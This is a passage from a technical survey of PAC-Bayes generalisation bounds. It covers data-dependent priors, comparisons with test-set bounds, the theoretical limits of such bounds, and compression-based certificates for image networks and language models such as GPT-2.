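| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | weights learned from 70% of the data | 0.0003 | 16.67% | 14.75% |

In the first row, 0.138 nats per example is about 8,300 nats over 60,000 images. Learning the prior from half of the images cut the figure per example by a factor of about 140. The certificate in the last row was almost three points lower than in the row above, although only 15,000 images remained for the bound instead of 25,000, so the extra 10,000 images helped more in training the prior than in checking the result. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet, 2021) tightened such certificates further, again with a split of the data.

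Dziugaite and Roy proved in 2018 that a prior may depend on the whole sample, with no examples set aside, if the procedure that chooses it is differentially private, meaning that changing any single example barely affects the distribution of the result. Alquier describes the required change to the bound as small. On MNIST, however, Dziugaite and Roy's tightest bound of this kind on the error was 21%, for a network with a 12% test error. When they fitted the data more closely, the test error fell to 6% and the bound rose to 65%.

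### The comparison with a test set

Anyone who splits the data could simply use the second part for a test-set bound instead. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, made this comparison for 14 published certificates, all with learned priors. They took the network at the centre of the prior, ignored the posterior, and calculated what a test-set bound would give for it at the same confidence. The test-set bound was tighter in 13 cases. Some of them:

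| Case | PAC-Bayes certificate | Test-set bound on the prior's central network |
|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam e-mail) | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| Electricity | 22.3% | 22.9% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.79% | 2.24% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.55% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, half the data for the prior | 19.5% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% for the prior | 16.7% | 15.6% |

Electricity is the exception. The comparison has two weak points, neither of which changes the result much. For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 rows, Picard-Weibel and colleagues used the network's error on the test images as a stand-in for its error on the second part of the training data, so the test-set bounds in those rows are estimates. For CIFAR-10, they also assumed that the second part had 30,000 and 18,000 images, when the training set leaves only 25,000 and 15,000. With the correct sizes, the test-set bounds rise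 by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the PAC-Bayes bounds are still looser in all six CIFAR-10 cases.

This is because the PAC-Bayes bound has KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) where the test-set bound for a fixed network has only ln(1/δ). The prior for the fully connected MNIST network would make about 606 errors on the 30,000 images used to compute the bound. Even if the posterior could differ from the prior without increasing the KL term, it would have to make about 40 fewer errors to offset the ln(2√n) term. If KL(Q‖P) were 30 nats, it would have to make about 150 fewer. A prior trained on 30,000 images has already learned most of what there is to learn, so a posterior with a small KL(Q‖P) can remove few of the remaining errors.

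PAC-Bayes helps more when the prior is spread over predictors of very different quality. Picard-Weibel and colleagues describe a case with 500 examples and two predictors, one perfect on the sample and one that errs half the time. A prior with equal weight on both has an average training error of 25%, so testing that prior could not certify anything better. The Gibbs posterior gets a guarantee of 6.2%, because a posterior on the good predictor has a KL divergence of only ln 2 from the prior. For the bounds in common use, they prove that the best guarantee depends only on how the training errors are distributed under the prior, which also matters for estimating sample sizes in advance. The learned priors in the 14 cases were narrow, so the posterior had little to choose between.

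### What can be said for the split

The usual defence is that the posterior learns from all n examples, whereas the test set never trains the predictor. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. Someone who certifies a network on the held-out half and then retrains on everything has a guarantee only for the network trained on half of the data. The strength of this defence depends on how much the posterior learns, which can be measured from the results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. On MNIST, the fully connected network at the centre of the prior had a test error of 2.02%, and so did the random network after training on all the data. The network at the centre of the posterior had an error of 1.86%, while ordinary training on the full data set gave 1.52%.

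On CIFAR-10 the second round of training helped more, but gave a looser certificate. With a nine-layer network and half the data used to train the prior, the PAC-Bayes objective that let the posterior move furthest cut the test error from 25.2% to 23.1%, with a certificate of 37.3%. A more cautious objective had a certificate of 29.0% and a test error of 25.4%, slightly worse than the prior's. In this experiment, PAC-Bayes could produce a better predictor than the split-and-test method or a reasonably tight certificate, but not both.

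Dziugaite and colleagues defend data-dependent priors as a way to study why a network generalises. They agree that the tightest certificate comes from training on most of the data and keeping a small part for a test, but a test-set bound only certifies that the network generalises. A prior that comes from the first part of training shows that the final weights are predictable from a fraction of the data, which is a fact about the learning algorithm. Picard-Weibel and colleagues reply that this shifts the question to the prior, which has to generalise from the first part of the data to the second before the bound can be tight, and that PAC-Bayes does not explain why it does so. This last point seems right to the extent that the posterior stays very close to the prior.

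A newer line of work goes after the waste in the split itself. Seldin calls the usual pipeline leaky. Once the first m examples have produced a prior, the bound no longer reflects how many there were, so a prior trained on ten examples counts the same as one trained on ten thousand. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, repair this by writing the risk of the posterior as

R(Q) = [R(Q) − γR(P)] + γR(P),

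for some γ between 0 and 1 chosen without the second part of the data. The last term is the risk of the learned prior. P is itself a posterior relative to some earlier prior P₀ that saw no data, so a PAC-Bayes bound on R(P) can use all n examples, including the m that P was trained on. Only the term in square brackets is restricted to the n − m examples that P has not seen.

That term is a difference between two losses, so with 0–1 losses it takes the values −γ, 0, 1−γ and 1. The term hardly varies when Q and P usually err on the same inputs, but the binary KL bound cannot take advantage of a small variance. Wu and colleagues therefore split the four-valued loss into a sum of 0–1 variables and apply the binary KL bound to each of them.

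The procedure can be repeated by splitting the data into several batches and using each posterior as the prior for the next. With five distributions in the chain and γ = ½ throughout, the bound on the first is multiplied by 1/16 in the final result, so even a loose first bound of 32% adds only two percentage points. Each of the other four terms still needs its own margin and contains the divergence between one distribution and the next. Wu and colleagues report that the procedure significantly outperformed earlier methods in their experiments. It makes better use of the examples used to learn the prior, which the table of 523 examples leaves out.

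### Losses on the way to a usable certificate

The sample sizes given so far assume the best possible posterior, an exactly known training error and a user who accepts a random predictor. None of these assumptions holds for neural networks.

Nobody can represent the Gibbs posterior of a large network, so researchers restrict Q to a convenient family, almost always Gaussians with independent weights. This restriction increases the KL divergence from the prior when the network's output depends on combinations of weights. Suppose that the output depends on ten weights only through their sum, that each has standard deviation 1 under the prior, and that the sum has to be accurate to 0.1. A Gaussian with independent weights must reduce each standard deviation to about 0.03, which gives a KL divergence of 29.5 nats. A Gaussian with correlated weights can constrain only the sum, which gives 3.0 nats.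 If the target is a 5% error rate and the network makes no training errors, the difference amounts to about 520 examples. Dziugaite and Roy suggested finding small groups of dependent weights and fitting their correlations. Changing the shape of the distribution while keeping the weights independent does not seem to help, since Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also tried Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, and found no consistent difference.

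The training error r(Q) is an average over infinitely many networks, and for a neural network no formula gives it. Langford and Caruana's solution, which later work adopted, is to draw k networks from Q and measure their average training error r̂. With probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws,

kl(r̂‖r(Q)) ≤ ln(2/δ′)/k,

so one can bound r(Q) from above by the usual inversion and put that upper limit into the PAC-Bayes bound. The total failure probability is then δ + δ′. Both Dziugaite and Roy and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used 150,000 draws and δ′ = 1%. If r̂ is 2%, the upper limit is 2.12%, and in the running example this alone raises the certified sample size from 41,900 to 46,100. With only 1,000 draws, the upper limit is 3.8% and the sample size exceeds 300,000. This loss is a matter of computing time, since more draws shrink it without any new data. But if every draw has to classify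 all 55,000 training images, 150,000 draws require more than eight billion classifications.

The last loss comes from the random predictor itself. Hardly anyone wants a classifier that may give different answers for the same input. The network at the centre of Q avoids this and is often more accurate. In Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' experiment with a fully connected network and a prior at the initial weights, the test error was 9.21% for the random network, 5.58% for the central network and 5.72% for a vote of 100 draws. The 31.55% certificate applies only to the random network. The general factor of 2 gives 63.1% for the vote, but there is no general conversion for the central network. With a learned prior, Q is so narrow that the three errors are nearly equal, at 2.02%, 1.86% and 1.89%.

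One can, however, get a guarantee for a single network drawn once from Q and then kept. The average of exp(n·kl(r(h)‖R(h))) over samples and over h drawn from P is at most 2√n, as in the earlier proof. Averaging over Q instead, with each term multiplied by P(h)/Q(h), gives no more than the same number. Markov's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1−δ over both the sample and the draw,

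kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ≤ [ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

The average of the new logarithm over Q is the KL divergence, so the guarantee is no looser on average, but the logarithm varies with the draw. For Gaussians of equal width and a divergence of 500 nats, its standard deviation is 32 nats. If the drawn network makes no training errors and its logarithm is one standard deviation above average, the certified sample size is 10,500 instead of 9,910. The guarantee fails if the user keeps drawing until they get a good network, unless a union bound covers the extra draws.

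This still does not certify the central network. Most attempts to do so make Q so narrow that every draw behaves like its centre. Dziugaite and colleagues explain that the KL term then becomes very large unless the prior predicts the trained weights very precisely, and most bounds of this kind have been vacuous. Compression avoids this problem because a compressed network is one item on a countable list, so Q can put all its probability on that network. Zhou and colleagues did this for SqueezeNet, an image network that others had already compressed to 0.47 MiB, and certified an ImageNet error of at most 98.6%. The aim of *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) is a guarantee for the trained network itself, without noise or compression.

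## 2020 to 2022: how tight a PAC-Bayes bound can be

Much of the excess in certified sample sizes came from steps that were later improved. Dropping Pinsker's inequality cut the sample size in the running example from 101,900 to 9,910, and learning priors from data reduced the divergence. Between 2020 and 2022, several researchers studied how far such improvements can go. They found a limit on how tight the standard family of bounds can be, and easy learning problems for which no prior gives a useful PAC-Bayes bound.

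### The best function in the family

The square-root, binary KL and Catoni bounds are all cases of the general theorem of Germain and colleagues, each with a different convex function Δ(r, R) to measure the gap between the two risks. With probability at least 1−δ, every Q satisfies

Δ(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(I/δ)] / n.

The number I depends on the choice of Δ. It is the largest value, over all risks p, of the average of exp(nΔ(k/n, p)) over samples, where k is the number of errors that a predictor with risk p makes on n examples. It is at most 2√n for the binary KL divergence and exactly 1 for Catoni's function. A steeper Δ makes the left side of the bound larger for the same gap between empirical and true risk, but it also increases I on the right. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, asked which Δ gives the lowest upper bound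 on R(Q).

The change-of-measure inequality from McAllester's proof gives most of the answer. Apply it to n flips of a coin with error probability q (in place of Q) and n flips of a coin with error probability p (in place of P), with f = nΔ(k/n, p). The KL divergence between the two sequences of flips is n·kl(q‖p), so the average of nΔ(k/n, p) under the first coin is at most n·kl(q‖p) + ln I. Because Δ is convex, that average is at least nΔ(q, p). For all q and p, therefore,

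Δ(q, p) ≤ kl(q‖p) + (ln I)/n.

A function can exceed the binary KL divergence by at most (ln I)/n, and the theorem adds exactly this amount on its right-hand side. Any value of R(Q) that satisfies

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)] / n

also satisfies the theorem's inequality, whatever Δ is, so no bound in the family can rule it out. Foong and colleagues reach the same result by writing Δ as the highest of its tangent planes. The floor is the binary KL bound without ln(2√n). In the running example it leaves little to gain:

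| Bound, with 500 nats | n, no training errors | n, 2% training error |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 101,900 | 283,300 |
| Binary KL | 9,910 | 41,900 |
| Floor for every Δ | 9,807 | 41,400 |

For a fixed data set, the Catoni bound with the best β reaches the floor. But one has to choose Δ before drawing the sample, and a function that gives a tight bound on one sample may give a loose bound on another.

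Foong and colleagues show that, for any Δ chosen in advance, the average bound is at least the average of the floor. In their example with n = 30 and δ = 10%, the training error is always one half, and the divergence is 1 nat on half of the samples and 100 nats on the rest. The best single β, about 2.8, gives an average bound of 94.3%. They print 83.6% for the binary KL bound, which cannot be right because the floor is 86.1%; their formula gives 88.7%. The binary KL bound is still tighter than the bound with a fixed β, because it adapts to each sample.

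It is unclear whether some Δ reaches the floor on average. Foong and colleagues represented Δ by a small neural network that can only produce convex functions and trained it to lower the average bound. When each sample had either 2% error and 1 nat or 5% error and 2 nats, the learned function and a single Catoni bound both came close to the floor. With 30% error and 1 nat or 40% error and 50 nats, the learned function again came close, while the binary KL bound was looser and the best Catoni bound looser still. In two cases with three possible outcomes, training was unstable for much of each run, which took roughly 25 hours. The researchers' possible explanations include a network that was too small, a learning rate that was too high, and the possibility that no function reaches the floor.

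### Can the term ln(2√n) go?

John Langford had raised a closely related question in his 2002 doctoral thesis. For a single predictor from a countable list, the PAC-Bayes bound has an extra ln(2√n) term that the weighted union bound lacks, although the problem does not seem to require it. A Δ that always reached the floor would prove that the term can be dropped.

The term matters when the divergence is small. With a divergence of 1 nat, 30 examples and δ = 10%, it raises the logarithmic part of the bound from 2.3 to 4.7. If there are no training errors, the bound on the risk rises from 10.4% to 17.3%, and certifying a risk of 5% takes 125 examples instead of 65. With a divergence of 500 nats, the term adds only about 1%.

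Part of the ln(2√n) term is just rounding. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that 2 + √(2n) can replace 2√n. At n = 30, 2√n is 11.0, while the exact value of I is about 7.6. Using the exact value lowers the term from 2.4 nats to 2.0. Maurer's lower limit of √n on I means that no tighter estimate of I can bring the term below 1.7.

A partial answer came in 2025. Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, replaced the KL divergence in the change of measure with the Rényi divergence, a family of distances with a parameter α. For a finite set of predictors and a uniform prior, letting α grow without limit gives

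kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ≤ [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / n

for every predictor h at once, with no ln(2√n). They illustrate it with 50 linear classifiers and δ = 2.5%. At 100 examples the numerator is 7.6 nats, where the PAC-Bayes bound has 10.6, and at 1,600 examples the PAC-Bayes figure has risen to 12.0.

This formula is the union bound, which already had a proof of a few lines, so the contribution is deriving it through PAC-Bayes. The result covers single predictors, not a posterior spread over many. With a non-uniform prior, it gives every predictor the penalty of the least probable one on the list, which is worse than the weighted union bound. Guan and colleagues call the question open, and *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (November 2026) still states its bound with ln(2√n/δ).

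### Thirty examples and a test set

With 30 examples, holding some back for testing hurts the predictor badly, so PAC-Bayes should be most competitive with a test-set bound here. Foong and colleagues tested how tight each kind of bound can be when everything is optimised. Each task had a single input variable between −2 and 2. They drew a smooth random curve, labelled each input by the curve's sign, and kept the tasks in which the two classes were about equally common. Each data set had 30 or 60 examples, and δ was 10%.

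They trained neural networks on 80,000 such tasks to act as the learning algorithm, turning any new data set into a prior and a posterior that make the bound as low as possible. They tuned β or the whole function Δ in the same way. For the test-set bounds, a network learned to produce the predictor with the lowest error on held-out examples. The PAC-Bayes prior could use from 0% to 80% of the examples. They then averaged the bounds over 1,024 new tasks. The project took 500 to 1,000 GPU hours, so it shows what is possible in principle but is not a practical method.

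The binary KL bound was the loosest. The best Catoni bound, the learned-Δ bound and the floor were almost identical, which suggests that a better Δ would gain almost nothing on these tasks. With 40% of the examples used for the prior, the Catoni and learned-Δ bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. All of them were looser than the binomial tail test-set bound with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing.

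The two test-set bounds differ in how they treat errors. The binomial tail bound is the largest risk at which the chance of k or fewer errors on the test set is still at least δ. The Chernoff bound replaces that chance with the simpler upper limit exp(−n·kl(k/n‖p)). They agree when there are no errors and separate as soon as there is one. For the 18 test examples that remain from 30, with δ = 10%, they give:

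| Errors on 18 examples | Binomial tail | Chernoff | Binary KL bound with Q = P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 21.9% |
| 1 | 19.9% | 24.4% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 32.8% | 43.2% |

If the posterior equals the prior, no choice of Δ can give a tighter bound than Chernoff, so matching the binomial tail requires a different proof. Foong and colleagues leave open whether such a proof exists. At the 95% confidence and 5% target of the running example, a fixed predictor that makes three errors needs 153 examples by the binomial tail and 186 by Chernoff. The extra 33 examples are negligible when the divergence is 500 nats, but not when a good learned prior reduces it to a few nats.

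The test-set method gave a tighter guarantee but a worse predictor. At the 40% split, its actual error was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes predictor, which had learned from all the examples. Holding out a test set is therefore better for getting the lowest certified error bound, but PAC-Bayes may be preferable for someone who needs the best predictor along with some guarantee. The tasks were very simple, though, and all the priors and posteriors were Gaussian.

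### An easy problem with no useful bound

The floor still contains KL(Q‖P), so it isn't useful when the divergence is huge. Livni and Moran proved in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) that the divergence has to be huge for some easy problems.

Their example is the threshold classifier. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to M, and each predictor labels numbers "no" up to some cut-off and "yes" above it. Suppose that one of these predictors is always right, and let the learner place its cut-off at the largest example labelled "no". It then errs only on numbers between its own cut-off and the true one. For its risk to exceed ε, all n examples must have missed a stretch of numbers just below the true cut-off whose total probability is above ε, and the chance of that is less than (1−ε)^n. So 59 examples are enough for a risk of at most 5% at 95% confidence, however large M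 is, which is the same number as for a single predictor fixed in advance.

A PAC-Bayes bound needs many more examples for this learner. Suppose that M is 10^100, all inputs are equally likely and the true cut-off is in the middle. After 59 examples, the learned cut-off is on average about M/59 below the true one, and its exact position depends on which examples were drawn. Even with a prior chosen with knowledge of the true cut-off, the average divergence is about 1 + ln(M/59), or 227 nats. The binary KL bound then needs about 4,500 examples to certify an error rate of 5%, and this number grows without limit as M increases.

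A better learner can avoid this problem. If Q spreads evenly over all cut-offs that fit the sample, which make up about a thirtieth of the range, the average divergence from a uniform prior is below 4 nats. But the problem returns if the only inputs that occur are powers of ten, all equally likely. At least 90% of the cut-offs between any two powers of ten lie in the last gap, between the larger power and the one before it. Q therefore puts nearly all its weight in the gap just below the smallest "yes" example, and the divergence again grows with the number of gaps.

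Livni and Moran show that for any learner, any sample size and any number N, there is a distribution of inputs, with labels that some threshold predicts perfectly, such that with probability at least 1/16 either KL(Q‖P) exceeds N or the learner's risk exceeds 25%. This holds for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

The proof has to build a separate distribution for each learner, because if the distribution were known in advance, about 20 well-spaced thresholds would be enough for a 5% target, and the divergence would be at most ln 20, or 3 nats. To find the hard distribution, Livni and Moran use Ramsey theory, the study of regular patterns that appear in every large enough structure. For any learner, it gives a large set of numbers on which the learner's answer for a new input depends on the training labels and on how many training inputs lie below the new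 one, but hardly at all on the actual values.

Let the inputs be equally likely within this set, with the true cut-off in the middle. A learner with low risk must mostly answer "no" at the bottom and "yes" at the top, so its probability of answering "yes" must jump by at least about 1/n at one of the training inputs. If that input had been a different number between the same two neighbours, the jump would have moved with it. The posterior therefore shows where a randomly drawn input fell. No prior can account for this in advance, and there is no limit to the number of places where the input could have fallen.

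The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) records two objections to Livni and Moran's paper. Reviewers objected that it used a PAC-Bayes bound far from the tightest. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's bound can fail too, and the floor supports this reply, because every bound in the family becomes vacuous as KL(Q‖P)/n grows. Reviewers also thought the one-dimensional task had little practical interest. Livni and Moran answered that the result covers any set of predictors that includes thresholds, such as linear classifiers with many inputs. Langford's margin example avoids this failure because a large margin leaves Q room to spread.

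A more serious limit on the result is that the difficulty grows very slowly with M. The theorem shows only that the number of examples must grow at least as fast as log* M, the number of times one has to take the logarithm of M before it falls to 1. For M = 2^65,536, taking logarithms to base 2, that is 5. With the theorem's constants, the difficulty affects a sample of just two examples only if the logarithm of the logarithm of M exceeds 262 billion. A cut-off stored as a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, and the plain union bound certifies 5% with 491 examples, which is about eight times the 59 that are enough but hardly prohibitive. The result limits what PAC-Bayes can explain in principle, but it does not weaken any existing certificate.

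*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends the result to other sets of predictors through their Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner who answers one question at a time and hears the right answer after each. For thresholds on 1 to M it is about log₂ M, since the adversary can always ask about the middle of the remaining range. If a learner for a set of predictors keeps its divergence bounded on every distribution, even with a prior tailored to each distribution, the set must have a finite Littlestone dimension. Thresholds on all the whole numbers have a VC dimension of 1, the lowest for any set with more than one predictor, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

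### Priors that depend on a ghost sample

One option is to let the prior depend on the data in a restricted way. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, imagine a second sample of n examples, the ghost sample, and pair each of its members with a training example. The prior may depend on all 2n examples but not on which member of each pair is the training example. The proof treats that choice as a coin flip for each pair, so the prior is still fixed before the randomness that the proof uses.

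This removes the difficulty for thresholds. Two cut-offs that label the 2n examples identically count as one, so there are only 2n + 1 possible labellings, however large M is. More generally, for a set with VC dimension d, some learner that minimises training errors has a divergence of at most d·ln(2n). With 1,000 examples and d = 1, that limit is 7.6 nats. Classical learning theory has long used the same method. Its standard bound for thresholds requires 2(2n+1)·2^(−εn/2) to be at most δ, which certifies a 5% risk with 625 examples for any M.

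The conditional prior also covers deterministic learners that return a single predictor. Given the pairs, such a learner has at most 2^n possible outputs, so the prior can give each one positive probability, and the divergence is finite even for continuous weights. Under the Bernstein condition, the bound of Grünwald and colleagues that holds on average over samples shrinks at the same fast rates as Catoni's oracle bounds. The version that holds with high probability has a remainder of order 1/√n, which eventually dominates, so the fast rate does not carry over to a certificate with 95% confidence.

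### Bounds on blocks of the sample

A more recent proposal measures how much the output reveals about a part of the sample at a time. Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, divide the n examples into J blocks. For each block they take the distribution of the learner's output when only that block is known and the others are averaged out. For losses between 0 and 1, the binary KL divergence between the average training loss and the average risk is then at most

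(1/n) × the sum over the blocks of the average KL divergence between that distribution and the prior.

With one block this is an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound for averages, which explains the word "MAC", for "mean approximately correct".

Their example estimates the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 from n draws, with a squared-error loss capped at 1. The learner returns a single number, the sample average, but the prior has to cover a continuum, so the ordinary bound is infinite for every prior. If the draws are split into two or more blocks, the output is still random given any one block, because it also depends on the other draws, and the divergence becomes finite. If the prior is the true distribution of the sample average, each block of m draws contributes ½ ln(n/(n−m)). The total is 0.69 nats for two halves and about 0.5 nats for blocks of one draw. With 100 draws in blocks of one, the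 average gap between training loss and risk is at most about five percentage points.

The method does not produce a certified sample size, because its bound holds only on average over samples, and someone with a particular data set wants a guarantee that holds for 95% of them. Computing the bound also requires some knowledge of the distribution that generated the data, since it involves averaging over the other blocks. Frey and colleagues looked for a high-probability version and proved that, in general, no good one exists. Even where the block bound shrinks like 1/√n, a bound of the same form that depends on δ only through a logarithm cannot be guaranteed to shrink faster than 1/ln n.

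### Gradient descent

Conditional priors do not give tight bounds for every learner. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) studies problems in which the loss on each example is convex in the weights and has bounded slope, and the weights stay within a bounded region. On all such problems, gradient descent's average excess risk provably falls as 1/√n if the number of steps grows as n², and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The known proof relies on stability, meaning that replacing one training example changes the loss of the resulting weights only slightly.

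Haghifam and colleagues constructed problems of this kind on which the PAC-Bayes approach cannot show that gradient descent learns. Both McAllester's bound and the conditional bound of Grünwald and colleagues fail on them. They then tried the usual remedy of adding Gaussian noise to the final weights, but enough noise to shrink the divergence sufficiently raises the loss too much. No noise level recovers the 1/√n rate, even one tuned to the data distribution.

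Langford and Caruana used the same kind of noise for their certificates, as did Dziugaite and Roy. Haghifam and colleagues suggest that their result casts doubt on this noise as a way to study gradient descent in deep learning. However, their construction is a worst case, chosen to defeat the method. The certificates for networks trained on MNIST concern particular networks and data, so they still hold. The construction undermines the hope that a small divergence is the general reason gradient descent works, since here gradient descent works without one.

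## 2022 to 2026: compression and language models

Zhou and colleagues had proved generalisation bounds for compressed ImageNet networks, using a prior that favours short descriptions. From 2022, other researchers developed this method further, first for image networks and then for language models with billions of weights.

### Code length as divergence

Suppose a code, fixed before seeing the data, writes each predictor as a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. If the string for a predictor h is l bits long, a decoder that reads random coin flips outputs h with probability 2^(−l). These probabilities add up to at most 1, so they can serve as a prior P. For a single predictor, the divergence ln(1/P(h)) is then l × ln 2, or 0.69 nats per bit.

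For a predictor with no training errors, each extra bit raises the sample size needed to certify an error of ε by about 0.69/ε, which is 14 examples at a 5% target. If the training error is 2%, each extra bit adds 57 examples at the same target. The 500 nats of the running example are 721 bits, or 90 bytes, about the length of a short sentence of plain text.

The code only has to contain the part of the predictor that depends on the data. The architecture, the decompression program and the random initial weights add nothing to the code's length if they are fixed in advance. An ordinary file has no marker showing where it ends, so the code must also contain the file's length l, which adds about 2 ln l nats.

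The best MNIST network in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* takes up 0.38 KB, which is 3,113 bits or 2,158 nats. Encoding the length adds 16 nats and ln(1/δ) adds 3, for a total of 2,177, since the weighted union bound has no ln(2√n) term. Certifying an error of at most 5% therefore requires 2,177/kl(0‖5%) = 2,177/0.0513 ≈ 42,400 images if the network makes no training errors, and 2,177/kl(2%‖5%) ≈ 179,300 if its training error is 2%. The published bound on this network's error is 11.6% from 60,000 images, which corresponds to a training error of about 4% under the binary KL formula. Because 4% is so close to 5%, certifying 5% would then require nearly 2 million images.

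With 60,000 images, a bound can certify a 5% error only if the network's code is at most 0.54 KB, and this limit assumes the network makes no mistakes on those images. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove more generally that, for a guarantee to be tight, the prior must assign at least a minimum probability to predictors with low training error. With a code-length prior, at least some of these predictors must have short codes.

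### Image networks

The 2022 method produces short codes by training in a small random subspace. The weights are θ₀ + Pw, where a random seed fixed in advance generates both the initial weights θ₀ and the matrix P. Training changes only the short vector w, so only w goes into the code. Each entry of w takes one of a few learned values, and arithmetic coding uses fewer bits for the more common values. For MNIST, the best bound came from 1,000 entries with seven possible values.

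The researchers tried many settings and kept the best, then accounted for this choice by adding the settings to the code. Their full grid had 720 combinations, so the choice added at most 6.6 nats to the code length, which requires at most 128 more examples for a 5% error target with no training errors. The next table gives the results for priors chosen without data. Its last column gives the training error implied by the bound and the code length.

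| Data | Compressed size | Bound on the error | Implied training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 4% |
| FashionMNIST (photographs of clothing) | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 63% |

On CIFAR-10, more than half of the bound comes from the network's errors on the training images. A longer code would allow fewer errors but add nats to the penalty, and the lowest bound the search found was 58.2%. More training images would reduce the penalty and make longer codes worthwhile.

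Code lengths also explain why the method fails on random labels. The 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 take up 20.3 KB, and if they are random, they can hardly be compressed. A network that reproduces them all also encodes them, so its code must be about as long, or ln 10 nats per image. The bound for a network with no training errors is then 1 − e^(−ln 10) = 90%, the error rate of random guessing. For the real labels, the best network and the corrections for its mistakes together take up 8.6 KB.

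The researchers also tried priors learned from part of the data. The search then chose zero trainable entries for the rest of the data, so the certificates of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet are in effect test-set bounds on the prior. This agrees with what Picard-Weibel and colleagues later found.

The 2022 bound is Catoni's PAC-Bayes theorem with all the posterior probability on one network. The language-model bounds that follow use the weighted union bound directly, which amounts to the same point-mass case.

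### Language models, counted in documents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The usual loss, in bits per token, is the average of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. That probability can be close to zero, so the loss has no upper limit and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply.

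Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved this by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If the uniform part has weight 10% and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, the loss lies in an interval of Δ = 18.8 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to it. The bound then has the familiar square-root form, scaled by Δ:

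R(h) ≤ r(h) + Δ √( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / (2n) ).

They applied it to GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 124 million weights. They trained the model on OpenWebText, which contains about 8 million web documents and 9 billion tokens. To shorten the code, they combined the random subspace with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change to each large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix and rank 4, LoRA leaves 6,144 numbers to learn instead of 589,824.

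The best compressed model had a bound of 12.12 bits per token, while random guessing gives 15.62. Its loss on validation text was 10.53. The same network trained in the ordinary way had a loss of 4.35, but its bound was a vacuous 70.76. Compression therefore raised the loss by 6.2 bits per token, and the penalty term in the bound added only 1.6 more. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. The formula implies that its code was roughly 10 to 20 KB long, depending on the mixing weight.

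For the ordinary network, the penalty is about 66 bits. It shrinks as 1/√n, so reducing it to one bit would take about 4,400 times as many documents, or 35 billion.

Lotfi and colleagues give only weak evidence for their conclusion that larger models get better bounds. As the model grew from 124 to 849 million weights, the bounds were 12.12, 11.96, 11.95, 12.10 and 12.01. The bounds on how often the model's first choice of token is wrong also showed no trend. Their experiment with shuffled text is more convincing. When they scrambled the order of tokens within each training sequence, the bound on first-choice errors became vacuous, so the bound does depend on structure in the language.

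### What n counts when examples depend on each other

The 2023 bound treats a whole document as one example because neighbouring tokens are far from independent. Documents by different writers are closer to independent, but web collections contain copies and near-copies. Duplicating every document in the collection would reduce the penalty in the formula by 29%, although the copies add no new information.

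Lotfi and colleagues point out that independence depends on how the documents are drawn, not on how similar they are. The way they are drawn also determines what the guarantee covers. If pieces are drawn at random from a fixed collection, the bound limits the average loss on that collection. It covers new web pages only if the collection is a fair sample of them. Lotfi and colleagues computed both kinds of bound and got almost the same figures, 12.09 and 12.12 bits per token.

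*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) used every token as an example instead, which raised n from 8 million to 9 billion. The proof doesn't need the tokens to be independent, because the difference between the loss on a token and its expected loss given the preceding text is zero on average, whatever that text is. Azuma's inequality bounds the sum of these differences, as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent ones, and a weighted union bound over the code completes the proof.

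The guarantee now bounds the expected loss from keeping every context in the training text and redrawing only the next token, so it doesn't cover new contexts. Suppose the text is a telephone directory in which each name determines a number. Redrawing the number after a name gives the same number, so a model that had memorised the directory would have no token-level loss but would be useless for any other name.

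Lotfi and colleagues had LLaMA2-7B, one of Meta's open language models, sample the next token for contexts from a training set, and found that many tokens remained highly uncertain. They also estimated the token-level loss of GPT-2 models of different sizes, which had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. However, the comparison included only four sizes, and almost any measure that improves with size would correlate strongly with accuracy.

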